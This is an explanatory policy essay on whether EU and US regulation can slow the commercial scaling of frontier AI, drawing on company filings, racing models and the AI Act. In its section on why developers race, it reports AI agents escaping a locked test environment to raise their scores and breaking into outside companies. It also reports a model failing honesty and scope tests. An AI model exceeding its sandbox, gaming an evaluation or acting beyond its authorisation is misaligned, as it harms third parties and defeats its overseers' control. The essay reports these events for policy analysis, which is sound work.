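# Can government regulation restrain the commercial pressure to scale frontier AI? The European Union and the United States compared

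## What would it mean to restrain the scaling of frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. Current frontier models write software, analyse documents and images, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies train them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete at or near the same level, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train large general models. American writers on policy usually call these companies "developers", while the term in European Union law is "provider".

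Developers improve their models mainly by scaling, which means spending more on computing, data, training and research. The EU has begun to regulate AI through a general law, the AI Act, with extra duties for the most capable models. Several US states have passed their own laws, and members of Congress are drafting federal ones. In a September 2026 poll reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing "too fast". Some company heads agree. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September for developers to slow down, and that in November his company offered shares to the public, partly to pay for further work on Claude.

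### What scaling consists of

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training the developer feeds it text and code in small units called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For this first stage, and for the usual type of model, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

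training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Legislators use such totals to define frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Several American texts set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and some add a test of the developer's revenue. The developer of the example model would therefore face the extra duties in the EU but not those in the American texts.

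More compute lowers a model's prediction error in a fairly regular way, but each further cut of the same proportion requires the developer to multiply its compute again, so training budgets tend to grow by multiples rather than small increments. Developers also need more data. They gather it from the web, license it from publishers, pay specialists to write it, and generate some of it with older models.

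Reinforcement learning follows this first stage. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. This uses a great deal of computing because the model has to complete every attempt before it can be scored. Progress also depends on research labour, since good researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. AI systems now do a growing part of that work. If they came to do nearly all of it, each generation would produce a more capable one with little human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) took this to be Anthropic's core business plan in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus the company published before its share sale.

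Developers also need computing power to run finished models, mostly to serve customers. A model often solves a problem better when it has more time to work on it, so a developer can raise capability without further training. A law that counts only training operations will miss that part of scaling.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes $2.38 billion of this to serving paying customers and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. The second figure is an estimate because Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides it. On that estimate, roughly two-thirds of the spending went on something other than selling the present models.

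### The commercial stake

The companies that build the data centres spend the most. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects their forecasts for capital spending in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $135–145 billion at Meta and $170 billion at Microsoft, or $720–740 billion together. In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. These forecasts and results are the companies' own. They cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate spending on AI, and overstate spending on frontier training even more.

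Anthropic has also confirmed its own figures, in a securities filing where a false statement carries legal liability. Observer, citing the amended filing, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to the end of September. The net loss for the same period was $104 billion, but about $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, which arose because a rise in Anthropic's valuation made the notes that investors can convert into its shares more valuable. In the latest quarter the company was close to break-even, with an operating margin of minus 3%.

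Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger. The amended filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That year's payments roughly equal Anthropic's current annualised revenue of $68 billion, based on third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts in the original filing, worth $630 billion in total, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If a government ordered the company to train less, it would still owe most of that money.

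Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion when its shares first closed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That figure includes employees' options and restricted shares, and would be lower without them.

OpenAI is not publicly listed, and its figures are less certain. Its reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion comes from one unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and OpenAI declined to comment. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cites unnamed sources for a run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) of roughly $50 billion at the end of September, and mentions another report of $70 billion. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue better, because a $70 billion run rate would mean that September alone brought in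 about $5.8 billion, well over half of the quarter's total. Press reports also put OpenAI's valuation in its latest funding round at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, though according to CNBC's account, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, the company raised only half of the $30 billion it first sought. OpenAI and Anthropic have counted revenue differently in the past, so their totals are not directly comparable.

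### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint means a change in what developers would otherwise do. They might train more slowly, stop at a set level of capability, release finished models later, or put more of their resources into safety. People often conflate these outcomes in political debate, but a law can easily bring about one without the others.

One form of restraint is to slow the pace of development. The American advocacy group Irreplaceable is campaigning for a halt to all frontier development, and its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. If Congress banned new frontier training runs for one year, developers would lose up to a year of progress, but they could still sell the models they had already finished. The ban would not limit what they built afterwards or require them to hire safety researchers.

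Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a different kind of restraint, a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The ban would limit how capable AI could become, but below that limit a developer could continue as fast as its funding allowed and release each model as soon as it was ready. The ban would also need a test that shows where the limit lies before a model exceeds it, and that test is harder to write than the ban.

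Delayed release has already happened on a small scale. Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023. Users in the European Union got access only in July, after Google held talks with Ireland's data protection authority. Privacy law seems to have delayed Bard by a few months in one market, but it did not stop Google from training its next model or serving users elsewhere.

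Some members of Congress want continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, which would add to safety spending because developers would have to pay for evaluators, prepare access for them and answer their findings. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after its funding round in May, according to Tully. It could pay for many evaluators without postponing a training run. The requirement could restrain scaling only if the law also forbade release until the evaluators were satisfied, which would make it a rule about release as well.

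One kind of restraint may work against another. If a law delays release but does not limit training, the company's internal models get further ahead of those outsiders can examine, and the company can use the unreleased models for its own research. Release can also be partial. In November Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model, and it offers one of them, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations.

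### Strong action and the available instruments

Government action is strong when it combines a binding duty, a body able to check compliance, and a sanction or a power to halt. Authorities that cannot check compliance depend on the developer's word, and an inspector who finds a breach can do little except publish it if there is no sanction or power to halt.

By this definition, the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026 is weak, however good the auditors are. The signatories accepted internal and external safety audits, but AP describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A mandatory incident-reporting system, which some members of Congress favour, would at least bind developers. That system would be strong if an agency could inspect developers' records and penalise omissions.

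Strength in this sense describes the form of a rule, so a strong rule may restrain nobody. For example, a government could use inspectors and heavy fines to enforce a duty to publish a document that every developer already publishes.

Governments can choose from several families of instrument, and most laws combine them:

- Disclosure rules oblige developers to publish or report facts about their models, tests and accidents.
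- An audit brings in outsiders to check those facts.
- Under a licensing system a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model.
- A fine makes a breach expensive after the event.
- Liability rules let people whom a model has harmed sue for compensation.
- A tax raises the price of an activity, such as training, without forbidding it.
- By emergency order a government suspends or restricts a particular model because of imminent danger.
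- Limits on chips or power act on the hardware and electricity that every developer needs, and so do not depend on any judgement about a particular model.

### What would count as evidence

Crediting a rule with slowing a developer requires knowing what the developer would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Ordinary changes in the industry make the problem worse. In October, Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to other companies delivering capacity late. If a new AI law had taken effect that month, its supporters could have cited the cut as proof that the law worked.

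Anthropic is a similar case. Its revenue grew by more than 140% from the first quarter to the second and by about 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to its models having lost ground to rivals' models. The company has also lacked the computing power to meet demand, so a chip shortage could slow it in ways that look like the effect of regulation. It is just as easy to think a rule has failed because spending keeps rising, when spending would have risen faster without the rule.

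Voluntary caution also makes it harder to judge what regulation achieves. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow its pace only if the whole industry does so. If Congress made such evaluators compulsory, the law would not explain their presence at Anthropic, though it might explain their presence at a less willing rival. An enforced industry-wide slowdown would be a much better test, since Anthropic has no plan to slow down alone.

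The most convincing evidence would be a change to a plan that already had a date. For example, a developer's board papers might show that it scheduled a training run, then postponed or shrank it after a rule took effect, with the rule recorded as the reason. Statements to investors or regulators deserve more weight than blog posts, because a company can face penalties for misleading either. Showing that a law had imposed a ceiling would require evidence that a developer had the money and chips to train a more capable model and did not train it because of the law.

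Comparison can help where documents are missing. If the same model reaches Americans in March and Europeans in July, European rules are a plausible cause, unless translation, demand or a shortage of computing explains the delay. A cluster of models just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would suggest that developers were designing around a threshold. That would show that the rule had an effect, but not that it had limited capability, since developers can also improve capability with better methods or by running the model for longer when it is used. A rise in pace soon after a court suspended a rule would also be some evidence that the rule had been restraining developers.

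Safety spending is not yet the easiest outcome to measure, though it should be. A good measure would track the share of computing and staff that a developer gives to safety research, using the same definition for some years before and after the rule. Without a fixed definition, a company can meet a spending requirement by relabelling work it already does.

A signed code, a published safety policy or a clean compliance report is weaker evidence than any of these. Each may show that a developer complied with a rule, but a developer can comply fully without changing its plans. Aggregate spending is also a poor guide, at least for modest effects. The forecasts of the four big data-centre builders span $20 billion from low to high, so the effect of a rule that cost them several billion dollars could go unnoticed within that range.

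## Why do developers race when their leaders ask for a slower pace?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, using software tools and working through many steps without waiting for instructions. They escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies: Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic had smaller failures of the same kind. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu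 Agency, 2026) dates the earliest to April.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case this became necessary. The signatories acknowledged that no company could step back alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording.

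Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He also feared that within 6–12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two would give researchers time for alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to safeguard them, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, but the rest of the plan depended on agreement among companies and, later, governments.

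Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the essay too, but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release.

Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and that some readers took the essay for marketing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives feed a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei's motives do not settle why developers race, because even a chief executive who sincerely wanted a slower pace would face rivals who might not slow down.

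### The pauses and their causes

Altman said in July that the intrusion had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company announced that for two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

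OpenAI stopped again in September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI resumed on 1 October with internet access barred for frontier training. NDTV dates the breach to 2 September, while an earlier Press Trust of India report dates it to 20 September. The halt was public by 25 September, so it lasted at least six days.

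Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks it had also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Customers waited a few weeks longer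 than planned for an upgrade.

Security failures led to the training halts, and company policy on test results led to the cancelled release. The companies attributed none of these decisions to a statute, a regulator's order or a lawsuit. Fear of liability may have contributed, since OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it gave security as the reason. These measures delayed training or release by days or weeks, and none set a limit on capability.

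Anthropic had already given up a firmer commitment to pause, and its restraint now depends on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards it must add as its models reach set levels of capability and risk. Until February 2026, the policy also included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Lawfare).

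### A two-firm example

A small example shows why a company might reason this way. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each decides whether to race or to pace. If they choose alike, they split the prize equally. A firm that races alone takes 90 and leaves 10 for the other. Racing also creates a risk of disaster, which wipes out all payoffs. The probability of disaster is zero if neither firm races, 10% if one does and 20% if both do. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything about real companies. They give these expected payoffs:

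| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A paces | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 9, B: 81 |
| Firm A races | A: 81, B: 9 | A: 40, B: 40 |

The lone racer's 81 is 90 multiplied by the 90% chance of no disaster, and the other entries are calculated the same way. If firm B paces, firm A gets 81 by racing and 50 by pacing. If firm B races, firm A gets 40 by racing and only 9 by pacing. Racing is therefore better for firm A whatever firm B does. Firm B faces the same choice, so both race and expect 40, although each would get 50 if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even when both firms fully understand the danger.

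The danger would have to be much greater to change the result. If its rival paces, a firm does better by pacing too only when a lone racer's chance of disaster exceeds 44%. Dividing the prize more evenly has a stronger effect. If the risks stay the same but a lone racer takes 55 instead of 90, racing alone yields 49.5, slightly less than the 50 from pacing. A firm whose rival races gets 40.5 by pacing and 40 by racing. Both firms would pace, so in this example the pressure to race comes mostly from how much a lead is worth.

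The firms could promise each other to slow down, but each would gain 31 by secretly breaking the promise. The promise might also be illegal, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter safety cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. Existing law may therefore be adding to the pressure to race. Amodei also expects that some forms of coordination will need government support.

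### When rivals can respond

In the example, each firm decides only once, but real companies can watch their rivals and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when this ability to respond is enough to make profit-seeking firms slow down without government intervention.

The model has two firms, and each chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot strike while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time and ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, rises or stays the same as that firm moves further above the threshold.

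Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. Firms that are level with each other and with the threshold can pace by moving at speed *g*, which keeps the danger at zero. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the real, changing hazard. They then look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans that neither firm can improve on by changing its own plan alone. The results for firms starting level at the threshold are:

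- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

The factor 1 − *g* is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of pacing. The lower cutoff is this factor multiplied by α − β, the value of extra capability to a firm whose rival gains as much. When the danger is below this cutoff, both firms would rather race together than pace together. The upper cutoff uses α instead, the value of extra capability when the rival doesn't change course. When the danger is above this cutoff, a firm would slow down for a time even against a rival that always raced.

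When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races at once. If it waits for a rival that never slows down, it gets 0.3396, so it races. It would wait if it expected the rival to pace after catching up. Altman's and Amodei's statements fit this case, since each says he wants a slower pace and neither will slow down much alone. If so, a government could help by giving each company good reason to trust that the other will slow down. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, trust will not help, and a government would have to change the payoff from racing.

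Companies can also hold each other to a slower pace by threatening to race. If two firms agree to pace, and each would race forever once the other broke the agreement, pacing can last whenever both value it more than a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for hazards that never exceed the upper cutoff. The threat works less well on impatient firms, which care more about this year's profit than about a race later. Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing give it a reason to want revenue soon, which favours racing in the model.

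Whether firms slow down also depends on where they start. If the leading firm is already far above the safety threshold, it keeps racing, because pausing long enough for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth.

Developers also keep their best models private for a time. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software. Fudenberg and Koh represent this privacy as a fixed delay between building and deploying a model, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then race unnoticed until the delay ends. If the delay is six months and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, the firm would gain a lead of three months of full-speed development before its rival could respond. For hazards between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than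 a critical length, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. Evaluators who reported on internal models would shorten the delay, so Amodei's first step would have a use beyond checking safety practices.

Nobody has measured α, β or the hazard for real developers, so the model cannot show which of the three cases describes the industry in 2026. It also assumes both firms know where the safety threshold lies. Real developers may disagree about that, and the more optimistic one may see no reason to wait.

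### Where the pressure comes from

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the incentive to race during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer in the model decides how much of its computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a developer's odds. In the main case, a developer one year ahead of both of its rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

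Slower development gives safety research more time before each new level of capability is reached, though it also means more time spent at each level. Where delay lowers the danger overall, Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a developer accepts it. For *N* developers the required reduction is:

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The term *r* is ordinary impatience. The term (*N* − 1)*r* arises because a developer bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The remaining term, κ(*N* − 1)π, is the contest for the prize. With three developers and Gan's main assumptions, the terms come to 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5% a month, or about 8.3% together. A rule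 that set one research share for every developer would leave only the 0.25%, because no developer could gain on another. The outcomes differ just as widely:

| | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

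Gan's estimate of how much the contest contributes to the problem depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The average is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger part.

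Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their computing into research. Gan estimated none of these inputs from the behaviour of real companies. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two terms leave unexplained. No contest strength produces that much racing if the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%, although Gan expects a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff to need a higher figure than a general survey. The 69 months are best read as a sign that the gap between racing and a common rule could be large.

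In the model, one company can do little alone. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. In the main case, developers do more research when they have more competitors. Two developers put 11% of their computing into research, while four put in 95%, the most the model allows. Publishing every capability finding immediately and in full would slow developers as much as the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. However, Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

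The White House Accord sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the gain from getting ahead stays the same under the accord, so the race does not slow. The accord could still reduce the danger if its audits led developers to do more safety research. If every developer raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Developers would meanwhile raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because racing would be less dangerous. With the same increase in safety research and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

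This result partly reflects Gan's assumptions that developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff and cannot respond to news about their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better information about rivals' internal progress can sustain pacing. Audits under the accord might therefore help if competitors could see the results, but the accord does not require companies to publish them.

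### How people behave in a simulated race

Both models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), published in July, examined how people behave in an online experiment. Its analysis covers 338 participants, each of whom played a company racing against one other. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which tied players shared.

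The more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback later and lose everything they had earned in the game. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers then searched the results for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their rivals. Among participants who were level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

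They also found that participants who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In rounds where both players had previously chosen Safe, the effect is just significant in one of the two full statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the estimates suggest that those behind chose Unsafe less often than those ahead.

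The rules of the game may explain some of the behaviour of lagging players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same game, points out that a player who finishes behind never faces the setback. Someone who expects to lose can therefore choose Unsafe at almost no risk, collect the higher payment and perhaps catch up. A lagging developer has no such protection, because its agents can break into other companies' systems just as easily as the leader's agents can.

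In a laboratory game, researchers can see how people respond to known incentives and change one while the others stay fixed. This experiment makes it plausible that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to another, but it cannot show how often a real company would cut corners. Companies decide over months or years, through managers, engineers, lawyers and boards, and their mistakes can injure people outside the race. Fernández Domingos and Han also kept a rival in every game, so they could not measure how much unsafe behaviour competition itself had caused. Pham and colleagues later gave the game to seven AI models and found no common strategy among them. Some models changed their choices when the researchers presented the same rules differently, which is a reason for caution about conclusions from any single version of the game.

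### Whether the market already rewards care

Some people in the industry think competition can favour safety. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a company succeeds by building carefully and its rivals then have to compete on safety too. Business customers have reason to want this because they give agents access to their files, accounts and software, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can do serious damage. OpenAI cited this fault when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it promoted the next version partly by claiming that the model's documents followed users' directions more closely.

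Liability also gives developers a reason to slow down. If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company may sue the developer, and a developer that hopes to sell shares will want to avoid many such claims. In the two-firm example, customers and courts could make pacing the better choice if they reduced a lone racer's share of the prize from 90 to 55. People who think the market already rewards care are in effect assuming that the true share is closer to 55.

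However, customers can reward only the precautions they can see. Buyers had no way to judge OpenAI's precautions before its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and they do not seem to have punished the company much afterwards. OpenAI's revenue reportedly rose by nearly 50% in the quarter of the intrusion, though the figure is unconfirmed and revenue might have risen faster without the intrusion. A reputation for reliable products also gives a developer more reason to test a model before release than to train the next one slowly. Musk's expectation that companies might withhold capabilities while continuing their research is consistent with this.

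Liability has a similar gap, because courts usually act after the harm and a company can pay no more than it has. Anthropic's stock-market value would cover very large claims, but its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. The financial incentive to take care is therefore weakest for the disasters that worry Amodei most. Anthropic probably has more to gain from a reputation for caution than any of its rivals, yet in February it decided that it would not pause without a significant lead.

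## What does EU law require, and how is it enforced?

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. That chapter applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It exercises that power through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

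### From the compute threshold to the incident report

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess falls outside the category, however much computing went into it. The model described earlier, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, qualifies because it writes text and took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider can do all of this without changing how or when it trains the model.

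Heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model above this total has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The total is cumulative, so it includes later reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. The example model would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through its first stage.

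The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider whose model is above the threshold may contest the presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider must show, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The threshold may also change, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as under review.

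Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. Developers plan runs of this size and reserve chips well ahead, so the notice may be due before training starts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise places the duty during the model's development. The Commission then adds the model to a public list, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The provider does not have to wait for permission to train.

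Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, contains the main safety duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of systemic risks covers cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

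These duties require money and researchers' time, so they probably increase safety spending somewhat at companies that did little testing before. They set no maximum for compute, capability or speed. Article 55 also does not define how much risk may remain after mitigation, and any restraint on scaling would depend on that definition.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reports. If talks do not resolve its concerns, the Commission can use formal powers:

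| Article | Power | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, directly or through independent experts | The information already gathered is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance or mitigation measures, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
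| 101 | Fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

A provider that disregards a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, however, mitigation can be required only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The AI Office therefore needs access to the model and people who can test it before it can order a developer to make the model safer. The provider can also offer commitments during a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Such a settlement might change a developer's plans sooner than a contested order would.

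The power to restrict sales is more drastic, but it applies to one model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who objects that a provider can claim to have fixed the fault or switch to another model. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks, which shows how fast a provider can switch. The developer of a restricted model could also still train the next one and sell outside Europe.

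Mitigation measures might also cover more of the development process. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has solved a safety problem. OpenAI imposed much the same limit on itself when it resumed frontier training on 1 October, which suggests that a developer can keep training under such a rule. The rule would make training safer and perhaps less convenient, but it would not limit how capable the model became.

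### The Code of Practice and the decision to proceed

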